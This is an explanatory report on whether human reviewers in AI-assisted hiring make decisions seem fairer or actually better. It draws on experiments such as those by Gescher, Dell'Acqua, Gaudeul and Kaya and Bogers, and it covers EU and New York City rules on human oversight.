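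Having the AI go first and a human decide last is safer, but mainly for applicants whose cases reach the human. To give applicants the system rejects what Yurrita and colleagues' interviewees asked for, Tarn would need someone who can review their files before the rejection is final, consider what the system missed and change the result.

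## Where has a hybrid been judged no fairer than full automation, or less fair?

In the hiring experiments described so far, participants judged hybrids fairer than full automation or about as fair. The argument against hybrids depends on cases where people judge them less fair, and the most likely examples come from four studies of other decisions, including promotions, school places and loans.

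Researchers may find that ratings of a hybrid and full automation are too close to tell apart, or that people reliably rate the hybrid lower. Only the second finding supports the claim that partial human involvement reduces trust in an employer. Suppose applicants rate Tarn's hybrid and its fully automated process at 4.5 out of 7 each, with a margin of error of half a point on the difference. Adding recruiters could have raised the rating by up to half a point, lowered it by up to half a point, or had no effect. All four studies measured fairness, so they provide only indirect evidence about trust.

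### Tasks that follow a simple rule

*The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions* (Nagtegaal, 2021) reports two experiments with public employees, 109 in the Netherlands and 126 in the United Kingdom. Kares and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that a hybrid can score lower on procedural justice than a single decision-maker.

Participants rated simple and complex decisions made by a manager, by an algorithm, or by the two together. Université Laval's *La perception des agents publics au sujet de la justice procédurale*, which summarizes the research, gives setting an employee's daily expense allowance as an example of a simple decision and appraising an employee's performance as a complex one. Each Dutch participant read one simple and one complex scenario, both with the same kind of decision-maker. The British participants saw all three kinds and could compare them.

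The algorithm scored higher on procedural justice than the manager for simple decisions, but complex decisions scored higher when a manager was involved than when the algorithm decided alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) add in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* that the hybrid's ratings fell between those of the algorithm and the manager, and did not differ statistically from the manager's.

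The hybrid was therefore rated less fair only when compared with the algorithm alone, on simple decisions. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach don't say whether chance could explain that gap, and other details give reason to doubt that the hybrid did harm. According to Université Laval, participants viewed it positively when a manager confirmed an algorithm's decision, even in simple cases. The Dutch experiment was also small. If Nagtegaal divided the participants evenly among the three kinds of decision-maker, about 36 people rated each, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

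Nagtegaal reports that adding an algorithm to a manager's decision-making can increase procedural justice for complex practices, but according to Université Laval's summary of the research, the increase is for simple ones. This conflict matters less here, because an employer that already automates its decisions wants to know the effect of adding a manager.

Participants preferred the algorithm for simple decisions because they saw managers as subjective and biased, and algorithms as objective. This fits the argument against hybrids well. If an expense allowance depends only on the destination and the number of nights away, a manager's opinion can't improve the calculation, but it can introduce favouritism. The equivalent at Tarn Logistics would be checking whether applicants hold a driving licence. A recruiter who could waive the licence for some of them would have no obvious reason to use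 that power. Choosing a depot supervisor is much more like appraising someone's performance.

However, clear rules don't always make people prefer full automation. In Kares and colleagues' bonus task, participants still trusted the hybrid more than the automated system, perhaps because deciding on a bonus takes more judgment than deciding on an expense allowance.

### When managers shortlist and AI decides

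The clearest failure of a particular hybrid comes from a student thesis. Gescher (2023), in *The Human Touch in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Decision-Making*, a master's dissertation at the Universidade Católica Portuguesa, compared three hybrids with full automation. The 797 participants imagined working for a company that was allocating promotions, bonuses or career training. Each read about one of four processes:

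- **AI alone:** the system makes the decision.
- **Manager first:** a manager draws up a shortlist and the AI chooses from it.
- **AI first:** the AI draws up a shortlist and a manager chooses from it.
- **Divided assessment:** the AI assesses the objective data and a manager assesses the subjective data, and the company combines the results.

Participants then answered 16 questions about fairness on a scale from 1 to 5. Gescher grouped the questions after a statistical analysis of the answers, and the table gives the average for each group.

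| Process | Overall | Consistency, accuracy and lack of bias | Chance to be heard or appeal | Respectful treatment | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 2.83 | 3.30 | 1.85 | 2.86 | 3.02 |
| Manager first | 2.91 | 3.20 | 2.17 | 2.93 | 3.12 |
| AI first | 3.00 | 3.26 | 2.26 | 3.15 | 3.12 |
| Divided assessment | 3.29 | 3.44 | 2.60 | 3.49 | 3.41 |

As a group, the hybrids scored higher than AI alone. Only the manager-first process did not clearly outscore it. Its advantage fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052) once Gescher adjusted for participants' trust in technology, automation and other people. On a separate question about how fair the process was, it averaged 4.38 and AI alone 4.32, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

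The hybrid had no detectable benefit. The overall averages differ by 0.08 points in its favour on a five-point scale, and the group sizes and spread of answers imply a margin of error of about 0.12. The data are therefore compatible with a modest gain or with a loss of about 0.05 points, which would be too small to matter much to an employer.

Participants' written comments were harsher than their ratings. Gescher sorted the comments into themes, and 54% of those about the manager-first process were negative, compared with 50% for AI alone. Common complaints were that the manager's bias could already have shaped the shortlist, so the AI could no longer judge neutrally, and that the AI would ignore soft skills when choosing. This is close to what the argument against hybrids predicts, that people will see the flaws of both human and AI judgment in the same process, but it did not push participants'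 ratings below those for AI alone.

The divided assessment did much better, at about 0.7 standard deviations above AI alone. It resembles the pairing that Newman and colleagues suggested but did not test, in which a human judges the qualities that are hard to measure. Participants liked the combination of objective and subjective evaluation, and many said that the human and the AI were each doing what they were good at. In this experiment, how the company combined human and AI judgement mattered more than whether a human was involved. The best and worst hybrids differed by 0.38 points, while the worst hybrid and AI alone differed by only 0.08.

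The type of decision made no clear difference to how people ranked the processes. For example, they did not rank full automation higher for decisions about bonuses. But every scenario gave one objective and one subjective fact about the employees, so none of the decisions was as mechanical as working out an expense allowance.

The thesis has weaknesses that matter most for its null results. Gescher describes the participants as employees, but 253 of them were students. She recruited many through her own contacts, social media and websites where people answer each other's surveys. About a third of the participants failed to identify which of the four processes they had read about, but Gescher kept them in the analysis to preserve the sample size. People who confuse two processes will tend to rate them alike, so the real gap between the manager-first process and AI alone could be larger than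 the thesis suggests, and it could favor either one.

### A person who looks at only some cases

In the hiring experiments, the hybrids mostly treated every applicant the same way. Two studies outside hiring come closer to dividing the cases, with the system handling most of them and a person examining the rest.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach recruited 1,598 Americans through Mechanical Turk and asked them about three kinds of government decision. Police send officers to areas where they expect violent crime, a school admits the students it expects to graduate, and an immigration officer places refugees where they are likely to find work. Each participant read about all three, with the same level of human involvement each time:

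- **Human only:** a person analyses the case and decides.
- **High involvement:** a computer algorithm assesses the case, and a person always makes a separate analysis before deciding.
- **Low involvement:** the decision usually rests on the algorithm alone, and a person analyses only some of the cases. The person keeps the final say.
- **None:** the algorithm decides, and nobody can override it.

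The table shows average fairness ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Human involvement | Policing | School admissions | Refugee placement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| High | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Low | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| None | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

Low human involvement was rated slightly better than none. Across all three kinds of decision, the gap was 0.20 points (p = 0.031), or roughly an eighth of a standard deviation. It remained significant in a regression that accounted for each person giving three ratings (p = 0.017). But the researchers found no significant gap in policing (p = 0.199) or refugee placement (p = 0.165) alone, and they report no test for school admissions, where the gap was even smaller.

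Despite those two non-significant results, low involvement scored higher on average than none in all three settings, so the averages don't suggest that token involvement is useless or worse. They do suggest that an occasional human check improves the rating very little. High involvement raised the rating by 0.56 points over full automation, nearly three times as much as low involvement did.

The occasional check may not explain even the small gain. The fully automated version lacked that check, but participants also read that nobody could override its algorithm, and some may have rated it lower for that reason alone. In every version with a person, that person could reverse any decision, so the experiment can't show how people would rate a reviewer who couldn't.

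The second study found no fairness benefit from adding human oversight. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 267 people about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank had rejected a loan application. Some participants were told that an algorithm had full control of the process, and the others that a bank employee oversaw the decision whenever the algorithm's confidence was low. The researchers also varied whether Kim received an explanation, whether Kim could appeal, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

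Yurrita and colleagues found that human oversight had no detectable effect on procedural fairness (p = 0.95). The data were about 7.4 times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one (the Bayes factor), which the researchers call moderate evidence of no effect.

This result does not necessarily conflict with Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's, because the loan experiment had about 130 people on each side of the comparison and could easily have missed an effect of an eighth of a standard deviation. Both studies are consistent with people giving a process a little credit, or none, for a human who sees only selected cases.

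Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people may think of a decision-maker as either human or not human. If so, they would still see a decision that starts with an algorithm's prediction as the algorithm's, even if an employee checks the doubtful predictions. In written answers, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, including some who had read about human oversight and some who had not. Participants might also have assumed that the algorithm was confident about Kim, in which case no employee would have seen the application.

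Having someone look at every case may not be enough either. Yurrita and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by another team in which a human supervised each of an algorithm's decisions, and participants still did not rate the process as fairer. Unlike in these two hybrids, the person in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's high-involvement version made an independent analysis every time. The official in Yurrita's later experiment on holiday rentals also used their own judgement before deciding, and that hybrid scored well above full automation. Weak human control therefore seems to explain why some hybrids are judged no fairer than full automation, but these studies provide no evidence that it makes a process seem less fair.

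### When people distrust the human

If people think a machine is fairer than the person who would otherwise decide, adding that person could plausibly make the decision seem less fair. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite two studies where people preferred the machine. In a survey by Marcinkowski and colleagues, students rated university admissions by an algorithm as fairer and less biased than admissions by a committee. In an experiment by Miller and Keiser, black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that black people were underrepresented in the local police.

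Both of these results compare a machine with a person, so they show where a hybrid might do badly, but not that it would. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's policing scenario is a better test because it included hybrids. Participants rated a human police officer at 4.51 and the algorithm at 4.50, so the officer had no advantage to add to a hybrid. Officials in the other two scenarios scored about half a point higher than the police officer. The researchers suggest the difference may reflect a loss of trust in American police after repeated abuses of authority.

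Adding the officer to the algorithm still raised the rating. With high officer involvement, the rating was 5.02, clearly above those for the officer alone and the algorithm alone. Participants may have thought that the officer and the algorithm would catch each other's errors. Across the three scenarios, they expected the high-involvement process to be the most accurate of the four, and that belief accounted for much of its advantage over a human alone.

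However, beliefs about accuracy did not explain why full automation scored lowest. Participants expected the algorithm to be about as accurate as a human, and adjusting for those expectations barely changed its disadvantage. Similarly, job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment did not value a human decision-maker more highly as the AI's error rate rose. An employer may therefore find that people still want a person involved even after it proves its system accurate.

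### Do people see hybrids as less consistent?

The argument against hybrids predicts that people will see them as less consistent and more biased than full automation. Overall ratings can miss this, because people might still rate a hybrid as highly if they like something else about it. Gescher asked about consistency and bias separately, as did Yurrita and colleagues.

In Gescher's thesis, no hybrid scored clearly higher than AI alone on questions about consistency, accuracy and lack of bias. The manager-first and AI-first processes scored slightly lower (3.20 and 3.26, compared with 3.30) and the divided assessment slightly higher (3.44), but chance could explain all three differences. Given the margin of error, the manager-first process could still be about a quarter of a point worse than AI alone. The hybrids' higher overall ratings came mainly from other questions, especially those about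 whether employees could express their views, influence the outcome or appeal.

The loan experiment contains the most direct hint of harm in the four studies. Yurrita and colleagues measured procedural fairness with seven questions and found that human oversight slightly lowered ratings for consistency and for lack of bias. These are the two qualities a person would damage if the argument is right. This hybrid was also of the kind that would damage them, because the algorithm's confidence determined which customers an employee would consider.

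This is little more than a hint. The researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and they examined eleven questions under several conditions, so a few apparent effects would probably occur by chance. They also write that oversight affected none of the seven procedural fairness questions individually, which is hard to reconcile with a real decline in two of them. Procedural fairness was the average of those seven questions and did not change, so any loss on consistency and bias must have been offset by gains on other questions.

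The participants' comments suggest that gains and losses might cancel out because a bank can't fully satisfy conflicting wishes with one process. Forty-four people mentioned the advantages and disadvantages of a standard process that treats everyone equally, and 39 thought algorithms helped remove human bias. But 47 wanted customers to be able to discuss the decision with a human, and 17 wanted the bank to consider individual circumstances.

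Appeals had a much clearer effect than oversight. Participants rated procedural fairness substantially higher when told that Kim could appeal (p < 0.001). An explanation mainly improved their view of the information Kim received, although it also seemed to affect how consistent they thought the process was. There were two kinds of appeal. In one, Kim could object and send more information, and the original decision-maker would reconsider. In the other, a different human would make a fresh decision from the same information. Participants rated the two about equally for procedural fairness but thought the human review was more ethical.

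When the scenario had no human oversight, the first kind of appeal went back to the algorithm, so no person was involved at any point. The researchers found no sign that this appeal helped less in that version. People seem to have valued the chance to get a mistake corrected, whether by a person or by the algorithm. A fully automated process with a good appeal route could therefore seem fairer than a hybrid without one. But as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, nobody told participants that identical customers could get different results if only one of them appealed.

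## Does the human in the loop make the decisions better?

A person in the loop improves automated decisions only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. In most experiments, people made the decisions worse or made little difference, although recruiters on one large job site treated men and women more equally than its AI did. The extra trust that people place in decisions made by humans and AI together is therefore not always deserved.

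Whether a hybrid is better also depends on what it is compared with. A recruiter using software can make better decisions than a recruiter alone but worse ones than the software alone.

Suppose Tarn Logistics' system recommends the right decision for a share *a* of its applicants. A recruiter then reverses a share *r* of its right recommendations and a share *w* of its wrong ones. The share of final decisions that are right is

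a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w

The recruiter improves on the system only if (1 − a)w is greater than ar, which means

w/r > a/(1 − a)

A recruiter who reverses half of a system's wrong recommendations and a tenth of its right ones can raise or lower its accuracy. If the system is right 70% of the time, she raises accuracy to 78%. If it is right 85% of the time, she lowers accuracy to 84%, because there are fewer wrong recommendations to correct and more right ones to reverse. To improve on the 85% system, she would have to be almost six times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a right one.

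### The freedom to adjust an algorithm

Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova found in an experiment, summarised by Oxford Law Blogs, that a human in the loop raises the use of automated advice but lowers accuracy. In autumn 2021, they asked 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. The students saw a short profile of each person and chose whether to get an estimate from a statistical model or from another human.

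Sele and Chugunova picked human estimates that almost exactly matched the model's, so students got nearly the same advice whichever source they chose. They told the students only that both sources were equally accurate, with an average error of 15 to 20 percentiles. Some students had to accept the estimate they received, while others could adjust it.

Students who had to accept the model's estimate chose to use it 66% of the time. Being able to adjust the estimate raised that share by 7 percentage points. Students who could adjust it also felt more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made them less accurate.

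The students were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did, they tended to change them by less. Sele and Chugunova see this as a failure to do the human's main job in such a system, which is to step in when something goes badly wrong. The students also adjusted the model's estimates less often than nearly identical human ones.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. Sele and Chugunova took their statistical model from that work. The model used data from an American school survey that began in 2009, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate current AI is. The student participants also had no special expertise and little information beyond the profile. Sele and Chugunova expect the trade-off to depend on how reliable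 the system is and on what expertise and information the reviewer has.

The students were in the position of Tarn's recruiters, not its applicants. If Tarn lets recruiters adjust the system's scores, they may use the system more willingly and feel more confident in their decisions, even as those decisions get worse.

### Do recruiters pay less attention to good AI?

A reviewer has less reason to check a system that is usually right. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, turns this idea into a simple model. A recruiter sees the AI's assessment and works out the probability *P* that a candidate is good. She can then check the file herself, which costs her effort *C* but always gives the right answer. A right decision is worth 1 to her, so checking is worth 1 − C. She checks only if the AI leaves her unsure enough:

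C < P < 1 − C

Suppose that C is 0.1. A weak system leaves her 80% sure about every candidate, so she checks every file and makes no mistakes. A better system leaves her 92% sure, so checking is no longer worth the effort. She follows the system and gets 8% of the decisions wrong, which makes her decisions worse than they were with the weak system.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software job. They had to choose whom to interview based only on applicants' mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew which choices were correct. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and they knew how accurate theirs was. All the recruiters could earn a bonus for accuracy.

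The table covers the 32 applications that followed a practice phase. The figures for recruiters with AI are calculated from the paper's regression results.

| AI's accuracy | Right decisions by recruiters with this AI | Right decisions if the AI had decided alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | – |
| About 75% | 75.4% | About 75% |
| About 85% | 74.4% | About 85% |
| More than 99% | 84.8% | More than 99% |

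Recruiters without AI spent an average of 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% AI spent about 10 seconds longer, while those with the 85% AI spent no longer than recruiters without AI. This fits the prediction that people put in less effort when the AI is better.

The evidence that the weaker AI led to better decisions is less convincing. The one-point difference in right decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The difference was clearer on a ten-point measure that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, but still borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

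The comparison with AI alone matters more for an employer deciding whether to add a reviewer. Recruiters who used the AI that was right 85% of the time were right about 11 percentage points less often than the AI itself. For every 100 applications, they must have reversed about 11 more right recommendations than wrong ones. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation without opening a file would have matched the AI, so inattention can't explain the loss. The recruiters checked too little, but they also trusted their own judgement too much.

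Recruiters could consider only maths, so the task left out much of what they might add, such as judgments of motivation and teamwork. The accuracy figures are also out of date, because software engineers built the algorithms for an experiment published in 2020. But more accurate AI is harder for a reviewer to improve on. To improve on a system that is right 95% of the time, a reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong recommendation as a right one.

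Managers in real companies have also made hiring worse by overruling a score. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. The more often managers overruled the test, the worse their hires were on average, even when they had similar applicants to choose from. The researchers conclude that managers often overruled the test out of bias or error, not only because they knew something it had missed. The study predates current hiring software, and its scores came from a test applicants took, not from an AI reading their files.

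### What happens when the recommendation is wrong?

A reviewer is most useful when the system makes a mistake. In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) tested this with 694 people in France who took part in hiring at work. Participants compared two CVs for a human-resources manager job, one that matched the job description and one that was clearly weaker.

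Some participants received no recommendation. The rest received one from either the head of a recruitment agency or an algorithm, and it favoured either the stronger or the weaker candidate. The table shows how often participants ranked the weaker candidate first.

| Recommendation | Weaker candidate ranked first |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8% |
| The human expert recommends the weaker candidate | 40.0% |
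| The algorithm recommends the weaker candidate | 55.4% |

Participants said they trusted the human expert more than the algorithm, by 0.44 points on a nine-point scale. They did so even when both gave bad advice, yet the algorithm's bad advice affected their choices more. Recruiters' stated trust in software is therefore a poor guide to how far they will follow it.

The algorithm's bad advice hurt participants' judgments more than its good advice helped. When it recommended the stronger candidate, the gap between participants' scores for the two CVs grew by only 0.09 points on a ten-point scale, which could be due to chance. When it recommended the weaker one, the gap shrank by 0.74 points, enough to put the weaker candidate ahead.

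This looks like automation bias, but Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux are cautious about calling it that. More than a third of participants preferred the weaker candidate without any advice, and some of those who followed the algorithm may have assumed it had detected something they had missed. Participants with more recruiting expertise were more likely to follow the algorithm's bad advice.

### Can a reviewer stop an AI from discriminating?

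Bias is harder for a reviewer to catch than a plainly unsuitable recommendation, because it may show only across many decisions. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied bias with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023.

The researchers first had 528 people do sums for five minutes and play a game in which they borrowed money and decided how much to return. They then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

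Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, either to hire for the sums or to lend money to, and earned more for choosing well. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. The researchers told those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite that warning, participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, though they did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Participants earned no more with AI than without it, though most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whichever version they had.

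The AI still changed whom participants chose. Those without AI tended to favour women. That preference disappeared among those with the fair AI, and those with the generic AI favoured men instead. The generic AI also led participants to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce nationality bias. Participants' own preferences also affected their choices in every group.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because participants so often ignored the AI. The reviewers rejected enough good advice that the employer lost its financial benefit, but the bias still influenced them enough to change which applicants succeeded.

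In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the professionals said they lacked feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They saw their role as representing their employer and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines. A reviewer with that attitude is unlikely to resist an AI whose bias matches what the company seems to want.

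Participants in Wilson and colleagues' résumé-screening study at the University of Washington followed the AI much more closely than Gaudeul and colleagues' participants did. Those who had no AI, or an AI without racial preferences, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. They were not human-resources professionals, which may partly explain the difference between the studies.

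### A job site where recruiters reduced the gender gap

The best evidence that a person can improve on an AI comes from real recruiting. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI gave a recruiter 100 recommendations from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could look through these and then search the database, or only search. Recruiters then contacted their chosen candidates, usually 15 to 25 per job.

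Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance with a ratio:

P(contacted | woman) / P(contacted | man)

Both probabilities are for people whose CVs were available at the time. A ratio of 1 means women and men were equally likely to hear from Jobindex, and a ratio of 0.7 means a woman's chance was 70% of a man's. For AI alone, the researchers calculated what would have happened if Jobindex had automatically contacted the candidates at the top of the AI's list.

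| How Jobindex found the candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiter alone, skipping the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiter who looked at the AI's list, all contacted candidates | 0.854 |
| The same recruiter, choosing from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| The same recruiter, searching afterwards | 0.876 |

In every arrangement, women were less likely than men to be contacted, but the gap was smallest when recruiters used both the AI's list and their own search. Even when recruiters chose only from the AI's list, the group they picked was more balanced than the AI's top-ranked candidates.

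The hybrid's advantage over AI alone is fairly solid. For the jobs where recruiters looked at the list, the AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, well below the 0.854 that recruiters achieved on the same jobs. The hybrid's advantage over recruiters working alone is less certain. Kaya and Bogers report it as 0.063 in their text, but the averages in their table differ by only 0.041. Recruiters also chose when to use the list, partly based on how difficult a job seemed. The AI's own recommendations were less balanced for the jobs where recruiters skipped the list, with a ratio of roughly 0.68. Much of the hybrid's lead over recruiters alone could therefore come from differences between the jobs.

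The site's design may explain why its recruiters did better than the reviewers in the experiments. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and genders in the search results, so recruiters have less opportunity to discriminate. The AI may have learned from choices that recruiters made when they could still see those details. Recruiters also search the whole database instead of only approving or rejecting the AI's suggestions, so they can find people it left out. A manager at Tarn who sees only the system's shortlist can't do that.

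Gender balance also doesn't measure accuracy. Jobindex doesn't know which candidates employers hired or how well they did the job. The closest measure is how often candidates responded positively when recruiters contacted them about a job. That rate was very slightly higher for jobs with more balanced lists, so there was no sign that greater balance led to worse matches. Kaya works for Jobindex, and the study covers a single company.

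### How much control do recruiters keep?

It is usually clear in an experiment when a person is deciding, but often less clear in daily work. Several of the recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed described accepting AI output without checking it. One used an AI agent that screened résumés and approved about 15% of candidates. She said she could "almost blindly" move those candidates to an interview, yet still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and had given the agent its instructions.

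Another recruiter used AI to filter applications and saw no need to double-check the ones it removed. A third gave hiring managers AI summaries of interviews and said people very rarely went back to the transcripts. If a summary leaves out a candidate's best answer, the manager making the final decision has no reason to suspect anything is missing.

These recruiters used current generative AI, so the habit of accepting recommendations without much checking isn't limited to the older systems in the experiments. But the interviews can't show whether this habit led to worse hires. Some recruiters also felt they had little choice, because their employers had told them to use AI more.

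What recruiters contribute may also be changing. Applicants now use AI to tailor their résumés so closely to job descriptions that some recruiters no longer trust résumés. Several said they relied instead on gut instinct or a candidate's fit with the company's culture. Surati and colleagues warn that this could bring back the biases that employers hoped AI would remove. They also found signs that recruiters, especially junior ones, were losing the skills needed to judge the AI's work.

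An example from outside hiring shows how rarely a reviewer may intervene. Officials in Catalonia use RisCanvi to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. They see its assessment first and then confirm or change it. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, they agree with it 96.8% of the time, even though only 18% of its positive predictions prove correct.

### What if applicants learn what the reviewer does?

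A hybrid can be trusted more than full automation and still make worse decisions. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, an employer using the 85%-accurate AI would have chosen better without the recruiters. Yet the job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study strongly preferred a human decision-maker, even one who saw only the AI's shortlist.

People may lose this kind of trust when they learn what the review actually does. Suppose Tarn tells applicants that a recruiter reviews every recommendation. A rejected applicant later learns that recruiters accept 97% of the recommendations and that the changes they do make worsen the results on average. She has reason to doubt the recruiters' ability, and also Tarn's integrity if it presented the review as a safeguard. She could end up trusting Tarn less than she would trust a company that had openly automated everything.

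None of the experiments described here tested that last step. The experiments on decision quality did not measure what applicants thought of the reviewers' performance. In the experiments on trust or fairness, people learned about the human's role at the start and were not later told that it was smaller or less useful than they had believed.

In Langer and colleagues' experiment, biased shortlists damaged trust in a human colleague more than trust in an automated system. But Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants knew from the start that an official would examine only some cases, and they still rated that process slightly fairer than full automation. If applicants learn that a reviewer does little, the hybrid process might therefore lose most of its advantage but still be trusted at least as much as full automation. Trust seems more likely to fall further if the employer had led applicants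 to expect a real review.

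## What must employers do where the law requires a human, and what helps applicants accept the result?

Human reviewers often fail to improve automated decisions, but many employers cannot lawfully do without them. European Union law restricts hiring decisions in which no person takes part, and employers cannot avoid this restriction by adding a reviewer who only approves the software's output. American law mostly allows full automation, though employers can still be liable if the software discriminates.

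Researchers have found that people judge a rejection as fairer when they get a specific reason for it and a real chance to challenge it. Other sensible measures, such as naming the person who decided, remain largely untested.

### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. The regulation's preamble lists online recruiting without human intervention as an example. An employer may still automate the decision if this is necessary to enter into a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents.

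Tarn Logistics' split by stage falls under Article 22 because the system alone rejects 900 applicants. None of the exceptions clearly covers this. Consent must be freely given, and applicants may fear that refusing will cost them the job. On necessity, 2018 guidelines from EU data-protection authorities accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist, but Tarn has only 1,000, few enough for its recruiters to read.

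Under the same guidelines, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If a recruiter at Tarn only clicked "confirm" on the 900 rejections, the decisions would still count as solely automated, and the review would not satisfy Article 22.

The EU Court of Justice extended this reasoning in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that people would otherwise lose protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

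The judgment concerned credit, but the same reasoning could apply to hiring software. If recruiters nearly always follow a vendor's score, the vendor may be making decisions that Article 22 covers, even though a recruiter formally makes the choice. The Court set no percentage above which reliance counts as strong. A recruiter who reads every file carefully may agree with a good system most of the time, so a high agreement rate doesn't prove that the review is nominal.

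An employer that relies on contractual necessity or consent to automate a decision must let applicants obtain human intervention, express their views and contest the result. For Tarn, that means full automation with an appeal route. Only applicants who ask will get human intervention, so the law requires the kind of selective involvement that can give identical applicants different results.

The European Commission proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025, but the change has not become law. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, reports that a draft from the Council, where member governments negotiate, appeared to drop the change. A later draft restated the Article 22 right with its exceptions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. The Council agreed its position on the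 wider package in October 2026. Negotiations will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

### What the EU AI Act will add

The EU AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Article 14 requires the company that builds such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output.

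Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A recruiter who cannot change a result, or who has had no training, does not meet that standard. Yet *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes teams that point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight.

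A nominal reviewer would therefore not satisfy the AI Act either, but neither article expressly requires a person to check every hiring decision. A trained recruiter who monitored Tarn's system and could stop it might satisfy both articles without opening any of the 900 rejected files. Those rejections would still be solely automated under the GDPR, so complying with the AI Act does not guarantee compliance with the GDPR.

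These AI Act duties do not yet bind employers. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them for recruitment systems until 2 December 2027. It left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying both.

Systems already in use by December 2027 will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer that installs hiring software in 2027 and leaves it unchanged could stay outside these rules indefinitely. But some vendors, such as Talenteria, update their products often, and it is unclear which updates would count as significant.

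### New York City regulates the tool

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, does not require a human reviewer. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers must have an independent auditor test such a tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates before using it.

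A fully automated process can therefore be lawful in New York City. The law does not apply if an employer's recruiters actually give other criteria at least as much weight as the score. Adding a nominal reviewer does not change the employer's legal position, because the score still determines the outcome. But in practice, each employer judges for itself whether its tool is covered, and outsiders can't easily check. Wright and colleagues examined 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found published audits from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had decided that it did not apply to them.

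*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day. Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, whereas state auditors who reviewed the same companies found at least 17 possible cases.

### Who decided in *Mobley v. Workday*?

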